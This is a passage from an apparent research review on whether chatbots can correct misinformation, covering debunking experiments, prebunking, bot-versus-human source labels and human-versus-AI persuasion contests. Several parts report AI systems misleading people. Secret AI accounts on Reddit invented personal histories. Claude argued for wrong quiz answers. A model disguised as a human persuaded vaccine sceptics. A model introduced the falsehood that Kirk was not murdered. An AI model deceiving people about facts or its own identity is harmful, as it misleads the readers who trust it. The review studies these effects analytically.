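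Half the participants talked to the model about their suspicions for at least five rounds. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information about the event and their sources, and the rest discussed with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the chat about pets in the Trump experiment and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact sheet. The fact sheet therefore lowered belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets.

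This suggests that facts do little to change a reader's belief until somebody connects them to it. A person who thinks the Secret Service let the gunman onto the roof gains little from reading the gunman's age and job. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model's replies also argued for a conclusion, unlike the fact sheet. But a system that attached the same page of background facts to every doubtful answer would probably change few minds.

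The model also argued differently when fewer facts were available. Investigators knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting the model used fewer facts than in conversations about classic theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked people what evidence would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources. It also argued that a lack of full transparency is different from a cover-up. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model argued about that case much as it does about classic theories.

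A rebuttal can therefore work without a decisive fact, by showing how little evidence supports the claim. The no-facts version in *Just the Facts* excluded this form of reasoning. The suspicions were also only days old, and Costello and colleagues suggest that people had not yet become attached to them. In that respect they resemble beliefs that a chatbot has just created.

It is less clear that the participants ended up with more accurate beliefs. For example, they rated whether hidden factors were behind the attack on Trump while nobody knew the motive. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against conspiracy theories, and it would presumably have argued much the same way about a real conspiracy that reporters had not yet uncovered. Costello and colleagues accept that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies, and hope that debunking would fail in those cases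 if the evidence is available. Since participants rated no suspicions that later proved true, the experiments can't measure how well they told true suspicions from false ones.

The fact base did not prevent every mistake either. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model's replies included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. A model that relies on outdated training data can introduce a falsehood worse than the one it is meant to correct.

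### Whether people get better at judging for themselves

A correction would be more useful if it also made people less likely to believe later falsehoods. The 2024 study found a small effect of this kind. After a conversation about one conspiracy theory, people's belief in others fell by about 2.5 points.

The results for recent events are uneven. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman was found hiding on his property, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the earlier believers about it. Those who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. The Kirk experiment had a similar follow-up, with 872 people, after a mass shooting at a Michigan church. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to suspicions about the shooting. General conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower, but once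 the researchers adjusted for who had returned, the difference shrank to 2.3, which chance could explain. The second follow-up deserves more weight because it was larger and the researchers had fixed their analysis plan in advance.

People in these studies might have carried over a general attitude without learning how to check anything. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested for that skill directly. They had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a model instructed to steer them towards the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

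People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points after they discussed the items with the model. The gain is less impressive because they were judging the same items again just after the model had argued for the correct answer. The researchers had also removed 6 of their original 55 items because the model got them wrong. In ordinary use, a chatbot would make such mistakes and sometimes talk people out of a correct judgement.

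On the new items, accuracy without help was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Rani and colleagues conclude that relying on the AI may weaken people's own ability. But everyone in the study used the AI, so there was no group without it for comparison. The unaided test also came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people may have been tired. At the start of the sessions, before any help, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance.

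The study is therefore weak evidence that AI help does harm, but it provides no evidence that people learned to manage without that help. If that holds more widely, a reader who needed a corrector for one false answer will need it just as much for the next.

### Warnings given in advance

A rebuttal can also come before the falsehood, which psychologists call prebunking. In Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, advance warnings worked less well than rebuttals, but a warning can contain the facts and arguments of a rebuttal.

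Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested articles written by OpenAI's GPT-4o on 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. The articles argued against specific rumours, such as that officials kept dead people on the voter rolls or that non-citizens were swinging the result in Arizona. Some participants read the articles, others went through the same material with a chatbot, and a control group got neutral material on subjects such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours.

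On a scale from 0 to 10, agreement with the rumours was 0.32 points lower in the prebunking group, and still 0.20 points lower when the researchers asked again after the election. These differences equal about 3 and 2 points on the 100-point scale used elsewhere, a much smaller effect than DebunkBot's. But the participants had just read the case for the rumour, and the result includes people who barely looked at the material. The effect was larger among those who engaged with it. Many users of a real chatbot would also skip the warning.

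The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. The comparison is rough because the researchers assigned about 90 percent of participants to the chatbot and only 624 people to the articles, so they could have missed a moderate difference. But the finding fits the result for single messages in *Just the Facts*. It also helps to explain why the fact sheet on the shootings did so little. The fact sheet and the election articles were both static texts, but the articles argued against the exact rumours that people later rated.

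Prebunking also lowered agreement with rumours the material had not covered, by 0.48 points. People may have learned something general about how elections work, or they may have become warier of any story about election problems. Asking them to rate some true stories about such problems would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Prebunking a misleading output requires somebody to know the falsehood in advance. That is feasible for election rumours, which come back every few years in nearly the same form. But a chatbot can invent a new reason for the closure of a town's swimming pool, and only a later reply can address that.

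### Paid volunteers and willing listeners

The people in these experiments differ from most people who read a false answer. They were paid, and in *Just the Facts* more than half had a university degree, compared with 36 percent of American adults aged 25 and over. They didn't know beforehand that the study was about conspiracy theories, so the sample wasn't limited to people who enjoy discussing them. But they had to write coherently about their belief, and the researchers excluded anyone who used a phone. In Study 2 that removed 483 of the 2,082 people who started. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone at a bus stop will probably give a correction less attention than these participants did.

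Participants were also willing to listen. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during the debunking conversation, 3 left during the chat about pets, and none left the fact-sheet group, although the debunking group was about twice as large as each of the others. The researchers cautiously counted those who left as unmoved. Without payment, many more people would presumably leave or never start. Costello and colleagues call getting people to talk to an AI about conspiracies a substantial challenge.

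Some believers are harder to persuade even when they stay in the conversation. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, the conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their worldview and by 14.7 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The conversation also had less effect on people who had heard counterarguments before and found them weak. A poor correction might therefore make a later, better one less effective, although these people may have been more stubborn from the start.

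Participants in these experiments got their false beliefs from friends, videos, articles and other ordinary sources, and had to defend them largely from memory. The model could produce evidence, such as figures for the strength of heated steel, within seconds. That imbalance may explain much of its success, and Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. When a model is the source of the falsehood, it can produce evidence as quickly as the corrector, and some of that evidence may be invented. In the bunking experiments, a second model did reverse the beliefs that a first had just created, but the first model was no longer in the conversation and could not reply.

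## The same correction from a bot and from a person

The woman in the pool example might take the reply under the chatbot's answer more seriously if she thought a neighbour had written it, or less seriously if she dislikes the neighbour. To measure how much the corrector's identity matters, experimenters keep a correction's wording the same and change only the source label, the information readers get about who wrote it.

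### Why a machine might do better or worse

A correction from a machine could help if people see the machine as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, write that a chatbot doesn't obviously belong to a party or a region, so readers have fewer reasons to suspect its motives. Readers may also find it easier to admit a mistake in a private chat with a machine than in front of another person. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, add that people may argue back less when they don't feel that somebody is pressuring them.

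On the other hand, people may think a machine lacks judgement. A chatbot has never examined a patient, and anyone who has caught one inventing a reference has reason to doubt what it writes next. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people preferred human authors for news, public health messages and appeals for donations because they considered AI less trustworthy or less accurate.

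Someone could also consider a chatbot both fair and careless. The two impressions would partly cancel out, so an experiment that measured only belief would show little difference between a chatbot and a person.

### A mock Reddit thread about vaccines

*Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) compared corrections from a bot and an ordinary user. The participants were 1,576 American parents, excluding those whose eligible children had already had all their shots against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. Most of the parents read a mock Reddit thread in which a user claimed that HPV vaccines increase the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. Either an account named "AI_checker" or another user then posted a correction, worded identically in both cases.

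In four of the seven versions, another user replied that their children weren't having sex, so they didn't need a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease. This claim either went uncorrected or received one of three replies. Afterwards, parents rated how true the claims were on a five-point scale, scored so that higher numbers meant more accurate beliefs.

| What parents saw | Accuracy about the autoimmune claim | Accuracy about the "not having sex" claim |
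|---|---|---|
| No thread (control group) | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| Autoimmune claim, corrected by the bot | 3.53 | – |
| Autoimmune claim, corrected by a user | 3.34 | – |
| Both claims, with only the autoimmune claim corrected | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Both claims, and the bot repeated its earlier correction | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Both claims, and the bot answered the new one | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Both claims, and a user answered the new one | 3.50 | 3.61 |

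Parents who read the bot's correction had beliefs about autoimmune disease that were 0.27 points more accurate than the control group's. Those who read the user's correction were only 0.08 points ahead, which chance could easily explain. But the bot and the user did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't conclude that bots correct people better than people do. The bot's lead over the control group was only just statistically significant (p = .04), and the gap between the bot's result and the user's may itself be due to chance.

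The user's correction may still have worked. Parents who saw it ended up roughly level with the control group, which never saw the false claim, as they would if the correction had exactly repaired the damage. Nobody saw the autoimmune claim without a correction, so the experiment can't show how much damage the claim did. Neither correction changed parents' general attitude towards the vaccine.

After the second false claim appeared, no correction from either a bot or a person made a detectable difference. Parents did no better when the bot answered the new claim than when it repeated itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that competing messages leave people with the beliefs they started with, and doubt that users should spend effort on corrections likely to meet pushback.

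Some of the benefit may still have survived, because in all four groups that saw both claims, average beliefs about autoimmune disease were closer to those of the bot group than to those of the control group. Parents who saw the "not having sex" claim uncorrected judged it as accurately as parents who never saw it, so the corrections had no measurable damage to undo. That claim is also hard to rebut because the children probably weren't having sex. The reply has to add that the vaccine works best before any exposure to the virus.

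Two members of the same team had earlier compared a bot and a user on a mock Facebook feed, using the rumour that hot baths prevent COVID-19 (Vraga and Bode, 2021, *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*). Either a World Health Organization "info bot" or an ordinary user replied with a graphic explaining that a hot bath doesn't raise body temperature. Both replies made people less likely to believe that hot baths raise body temperature, with no significant difference between them. But the graphic carried the organisation's name in both cases, so both the bot and the user had its authority behind them.

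### Labels on a whole conversation

A label might matter more in a long exchange than on a single post. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, for example that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. All the treated participants talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Some knew this, others thought they were talking to an expert, and the rest thought they were talking to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

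The conversations worked under every label, and 29 percent of participants switched to the accurate belief. *Artificial Influence?* reports that the expert label was significantly more effective than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label was not. The fellow respondent was also presented as human, so expertise seems to have mattered more than being human. Participants' views of AI's objectivity and knowledge made no detectable difference to how well the ChatGPT label worked, so the results don't support the idea that ChatGPT persuades people because they consider it impartial.

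Boissin and colleagues, who include the researchers behind DebunkBot, found no advantage in presenting a chatbot as an expert rather than an AI. In their experiment, 955 people talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one. Half thought they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a more human style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between labels or styles. This supports the suggestion by Costello and colleagues that people could match the model if they had the same evidence.

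Ballot and colleagues got a very different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. After exclusions, their sample was 554 people in the US and the UK with negative attitudes towards the vaccine, most of whom had three rounds of debate with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the deception, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours.

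Belief fell by about 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human label. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. An analysis linked the difference in belief to perceived neutrality. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so those who found the debate convincing may have rated their partner more generously.

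Part of the gap could also come from the researchers' decision to exclude 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human. The 182 who remained may have been unusually trusting, while the AI-label group still contained sceptics. If the 87 had stayed in and had not changed their minds at all, the average fall under the human label would have been about 9 points, still slightly more than under the AI label.

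Ballot and colleagues suggest two further reasons why their results differ from those of Boissin and colleagues. People may be warier of machines when their own health is at stake, and bad experiences with chatbots may have made them more cautious over time. If they are right about the second reason, older experiments overstate how favourably people now react to an AI label.

A machine-written correction that passes for a person's work is itself a misleading output, because it gives the reader a false belief about its author. Companies or campaigners might still take these results as a reason to hide that a machine wrote a correction, but people may find out. Goel points to an undercover experiment on Reddit by a team at the University of Zurich, in which users talked to an AI without having agreed to take part, and fears that such episodes will make the public more sceptical of AI in general.

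### Labels that people overlook

If readers don't notice a label, changing it can't affect what they believe. In the vaccine experiment, only 46 to 60 percent of parents, depending on the version they saw, correctly identified who had made the first correction. Only 37 to 49 percent did so for the second, and their answers were not significantly related to the version they had seen. The comparison between bot and user in the longer threads therefore provides almost no evidence about whether people trust bots.

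Suppose a bot label reduces a correction's effect by 4 points among readers who notice the label, and half of them do. The average difference between the groups is then 2 points, and the researchers need about four times as many participants to detect it. With only enough participants to detect a 4-point effect, they could easily miss the 2-point one and report that labels don't matter.

Tang and colleagues looked separately at the parents who remembered correctly whether a bot or a person had made the correction, and found largely the same results. The one exception was that, among these parents, those who saw the bot answer the new claim had more accurate beliefs about autoimmune disease than the control group. But people who remember a username probably read more carefully in general, so this is no longer a clean comparison. Tang and colleagues also point out that people on real social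 media often forget who wrote what. Their result may therefore be a fair guide to what happens when a platform puts a small label on a bot, even if we can learn little from it about how people react when they know a bot wrote the reply.

In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 45 percent of the people with an "expert" partner clearly described that partner as human in their comments, and 21 percent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result, but the label was still weaker than the researchers intended.

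The null result from Gallegos and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because nearly all participants believed the label they saw. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans messages written by GPT-4o in favour of little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The label said that either an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written the message, and some participants saw no label. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, and 89.3 percent of those who saw the human label believed theirs.

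The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The increase was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8. The experiment therefore rules out a very large penalty for the AI label, but not one that removes a quarter of the effect. Among older participants, the messages raised support by about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. The messages also argued for policies on which most people had no firm opinion, and people have more reason to look for faults in the source when it challenges something they believe.

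### Weak corrections suffer more from labels

A label saying whether a human or an AI wrote a correction may matter most when the correction is unconvincing. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (Zhou, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested this with MUSE, a program that searches the web, favors reliable publishers and uses a language model to write a correction with links. Each of 988 Americans saw a social media post and a correction from MUSE, from GPT-4 without the searches, or from a human volunteer. Only some participants learned whether a human or an AI had written the correction.

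Disclosing the correction's source didn't significantly change how trustworthy people found the correction or whether they would share the post. But withholding the source strengthened their correct belief that the post was misleading, from 4.4 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, an increase of 8 percent. The benefit appeared mainly for the less effective corrections, those from GPT-4 alone and from volunteers whose notes had average ratings. MUSE's corrections and the best human ones worked about equally well with or without disclosure.

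Distrust of machines doesn't fully explain this pattern, because disclosure also seems to have weakened mediocre corrections by humans. Perhaps any information about an author gives readers an excuse to dismiss a message they already find unconvincing. Zhou and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction but not later. Most of the posts were misleading, so the results don't show whether people also became more suspicious of accurate posts.

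In a related result, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people were more lenient towards faulty reasoning in comments labelled as human, and about as critical of it under an AI label as with no label. Among 415 people who had correctly identified the label they saw, the average rating for the logic of a faulty comment was 3.35 under a human label, 2.48 under an AI label and 2.35 with no label. The label made no detectable difference for comments with sound reasoning, so a corrector with good evidence may gain little from using a human name.

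### What people assume about an automated checker

People may also judge an automated checker by how often they expect it to be right. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 1,372 American adults in total. Participants read the false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then explained that gun ownership hadn't changed, so it couldn't have caused the fall in crime.

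In the first study, people expected the checker to be right about 70 percent of the time on average, but individual guesses ranged from 0 to 100 percent. After the correction, supporters of gun control were still more likely than opponents to believe the claim. People who trusted AI more considered the checker more reliable, but they didn't reject the claim significantly more often.

In the second study, participants learned that the checker was either 67 or 97 percent accurate. With the higher figure, they believed the false claim less, and their prior views had less effect on their belief. The researchers combined general political outlook and attitudes to gun control into one seven-point measure. Each additional point in favour of gun control was associated with 0.43 points more belief in the claim with the 67 percent figure and 0.28 points more with the 97 percent figure, on a scale from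 −3 to 3. Supporters of gun control also rated the checker as less reliable than opponents did, perhaps because its verdict was unwelcome to them.

These results fit the idea that people doubt a machine's judgement, but people seem to use that doubt selectively. When a checker is wrong a third of the time, they have a respectable reason to ignore a verdict they dislike. They may treat human fact-checkers the same way, as they did in earlier research that Amaddio and colleagues cite. The new studies had no human checker and no group without a correction. In the team's earlier experiments, the correlation between attitudes to gun control and belief in the claim was .44 without a correction. In the new studies, it was .34 with the 67 percent checker and .23 with the 97 percent checker. Even the 67 percent checker may therefore have weakened the influence of those attitudes, though this compares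 people from separate studies.

The evidence on whether people see machines as impartial is mixed. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew AI had been involved. Ballot and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Republicans consider AI fact-checks less biased than human ones. But the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment in two countries in which AI fact-checking worked mostly on progressives.

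In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the role of impartiality more directly by making ChatGPT seem biased to some participants. They had 2,144 Americans talk to it about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, one group read that the model had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points in this group, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points among people who read no warning.

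The warning therefore removed 28 percent of the effect. People who read it wrote more and argued back more, much like those who read the intent warning in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. A reputation for fairness evidently helps a machine correct people, but most of the effect remained despite the warning. The warning probably didn't convince everyone that ChatGPT was biased, so perceived fairness may account for more than 28 percent of the effect.

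### When a machine also told the falsehood

None of these experiments tested corrections of false claims made by a machine. The claims came from human users or the experimenters' materials, or were ones participants already believed. When one chatbot corrects another, the reader's opinion of machines affects how much they believe both the false claim and the correction.

If people see machines as impartial, they will trust the chatbot that misled them as well as the bot that corrects it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well against a falsehood from a credible source, so the correcting bot might gain no overall advantage from being trusted. If people doubt machines' judgement, they may never have fully believed the falsehood, but they will doubt the correction too. Pointing out a chatbot's mistake could even remind them that the correcting bot might make the same kind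 of mistake. A person correcting the chatbot would then have an advantage over a bot that they wouldn't have when correcting another person.

The bunking experiments show that a machine can correct another machine's falsehoods despite all this. But no group received the same rebuttal attributed to a person, so the experiments can't show whether a person would have done better. Testing that would take at least four groups, one for each combination of who made the false claim (a chatbot or a person) and who the same correction was attributed to (a chatbot or a person). The labels would also have to be prominent enough for nearly everyone to notice them.

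## A human against a model: the persuasion contests

The experiments on source labels kept a correction's wording the same, whoever was said to have written it. Real correctors write their own replies. A neighbour who contradicts the chatbot about the pool will probably type a few sentences, while the chatbot can answer every follow-up question with a full page. Her chances of being believed depend partly on how persuasive people are compared with models.

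*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. The models were instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much further the conversation moved participants' ratings than this chat did.

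| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
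| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers made the human side as strong as they could. The tournament had 1,154 entrants. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue. All the groups except the ordinary laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, about £8.50 on average, based on how they did relative to the AI.

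During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They also saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group only with the AI in the same experiment, which is a slightly different calculation from the one in the table. In this comparison, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. But the debaters themselves improved by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

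The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

These contests were about policy opinions, which have no correct answer. A corrector argues for the truth, which might make up for a lack of skill. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a quiz of two-answer questions. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for persuading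 them.

Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1 percent when a person did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4 percent when a person did. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer.

Truthful people persuaded quiz takers far more often than a deceptive Claude did, but many quiz takers would have picked the right answer anyway, so the result is less encouraging for human correctors than the 85 percent figure suggests. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. A reader seeing a chatbot's first false answer has had no such chance to become wary. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people often start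 out trusting AI advisers more than human ones.

### Speed and length

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI held to roughly the debaters' length and pace. It averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds between messages.

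Slowing the AI eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points in either direction. The slowed AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. The models' advantage over expert debaters therefore seems to come mostly from saying more in the time available, not from greater rhetorical skill.

Hackenburg and colleagues think factual claims are the important part of what persuaders say. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation (claim density). The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. Slowing the AI down also lowered two of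 people's ratings by about 12 points each, how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, but lowered ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because the restriction changed length, pace and claims at once. Claim counts also don't explain the debaters' results well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that the debaters made roughly three claims before coaching and between four and five afterwards. Yet they tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in some other way.

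Longer advice also does little if the adviser isn't pushing for a particular choice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a charity. Some discussed the decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The model averaged 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 64.5. People rated the model as much more trustworthy and convincing, but the amounts they gave did not differ significantly between the three groups.

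The advisers in that experiment had no instructions to persuade, and when they suggested a donation, the model and the humans named almost the same amount, about £36. The model's advice also mostly supported what people already planned to do. The result therefore doesn't contradict the contests, but it is a reason not to judge a corrector by how convincing people say it is.

Participants in the contests could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is a more worrying finding for correctors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were both associated with a feeling of having learned a lot, and they had about the same association with persuasion.

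So a person who corrects a chatbot can't assume that readers have already noticed its weakest claims or will notice that hers are better. She has to point out both, which makes her correction longer.

### Whether a rebuttal must answer every claim

Suppose the chatbot has made 37 claims about the pool and the neighbour wants to answer each in 50 words, for a total of 1,850 words. At the debaters' rate of 54 words every 95 seconds, she would need about 54 minutes, nearly four times as long as the typical conversation in the contests. If she had only 14 minutes, she could answer nine claims. This doesn't include time to look anything up, and the chatbot could reply to her within a second.

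She may not have to answer all 37 claims. If only about a fifth are mostly false, as in the bunking experiment where the model could invent evidence, she could write seven 50-word answers in ten minutes. But she would first have to check all 37 claims to find those seven, and if the chatbot was paltering (misleading with true statements), there may be no false claims to find.

How much she can safely ignore depends on why making many claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. Each explanation would call for a different kind of rebuttal.

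Every claim may add a little to the reader's belief. If so, each claim the neighbour doesn't rebut keeps its effect, and a thorough rebuttal is better than a short one.

Or perhaps a long list is just more likely to include the one argument that appeals to the reader. In that case the neighbour should ask her which claim convinced her and answer that one well, much as DebunkBot did. Someone who replies under a public post has to guess which claim convinced its readers.

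The remaining possibility is that people judge a case's strength by the number of arguments, without weighing each one. A short reply would then look weak beside a long answer, even if the reply was entirely correct. The neighbour might do best to show that two or three of the chatbot's most impressive claims are invented, so that people are no longer persuaded by the length of the list. Nobody seems to have tested this.

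In *Just the Facts*, half-length conversations worked at least as well as standard ones, which is some evidence that a corrector doesn't need to write as much as the text she is correcting. But at the debaters' average reply length, even a half-length conversation would take about 11 replies, and the contests allowed only ten.

The speed gap matters most in a live chat. A person replying to a post can take hours, look things up and paste in an answer she wrote earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The researchers acknowledge that the pasting rule may have slowed people down compared with real settings.

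Even without a time limit, people may not be more persuasive than models. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how the Zurich team secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Forum members can write at whatever length and pace they like, which suggests that speed isn't a model's only advantage. But the accounts also invented personal histories, including one as a trauma counsellor, so part of their success may have come from lies that most people would not tell.

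### The campaign videos

Not every comparison has favoured the models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, combined earlier studies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between messages from models and from humans (g = 0.02; g, like d, expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations).

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with material that political campaigns use. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents, watched a three-minute video on the subject, or saw something unrelated. In the video, a teacher talked about excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration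 status. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for help with college costs by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35.

A second experiment, with 5,267 people, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three different policies, and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot again did no better, and the advertisements were slightly more persuasive on one of the two measures.

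A one-minute advertisement contains about 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace, yet it was about as persuasive as a chatbot that typically wrote 281. A person telling a good story on camera can evidently persuade people without making many claims. However, campaigns choose their advertisements carefully, and the teacher's video had already done unusually well in earlier research, so an ordinary person's first attempt would probably be less persuasive.

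This result no longer holds for newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison with four models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. On college fees, the chatbots raised the share of people in support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

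The newer chatbots also wrote much more, typically 614 words per conversation. That fits the idea that models get their advantage from writing more, but the models differed in other ways too. An instruction to persuade with information, which the contests also used, made no difference overall but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so more facts don't seem to help every model.

The 2025 work also raised the problem of getting people to talk to a model at all. Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with their bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, fewer than 1 percent wrote the bot two or more messages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the main limit is getting people's attention, which is harder than persuading somebody who is already listening.

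This protects people from chatbots that contact them unprompted, but it doesn't protect the woman who opened a chatbot herself to ask about the pool. Her neighbour, however, has to get her attention before the rebuttal can have any effect.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people from their first three experiments for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, little of the change in opinion remained.

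| | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, while the human persuaders' remaining effect could easily be zero. The researchers had not planned the follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results.

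Much of the fading may happen in the first few weeks. In the experiment with the teacher's video, Chen and colleagues asked participants again after five weeks. Both the short video and the chatbot had kept about 56 percent of their effect, even though only the chatbot had responded to people's own views.

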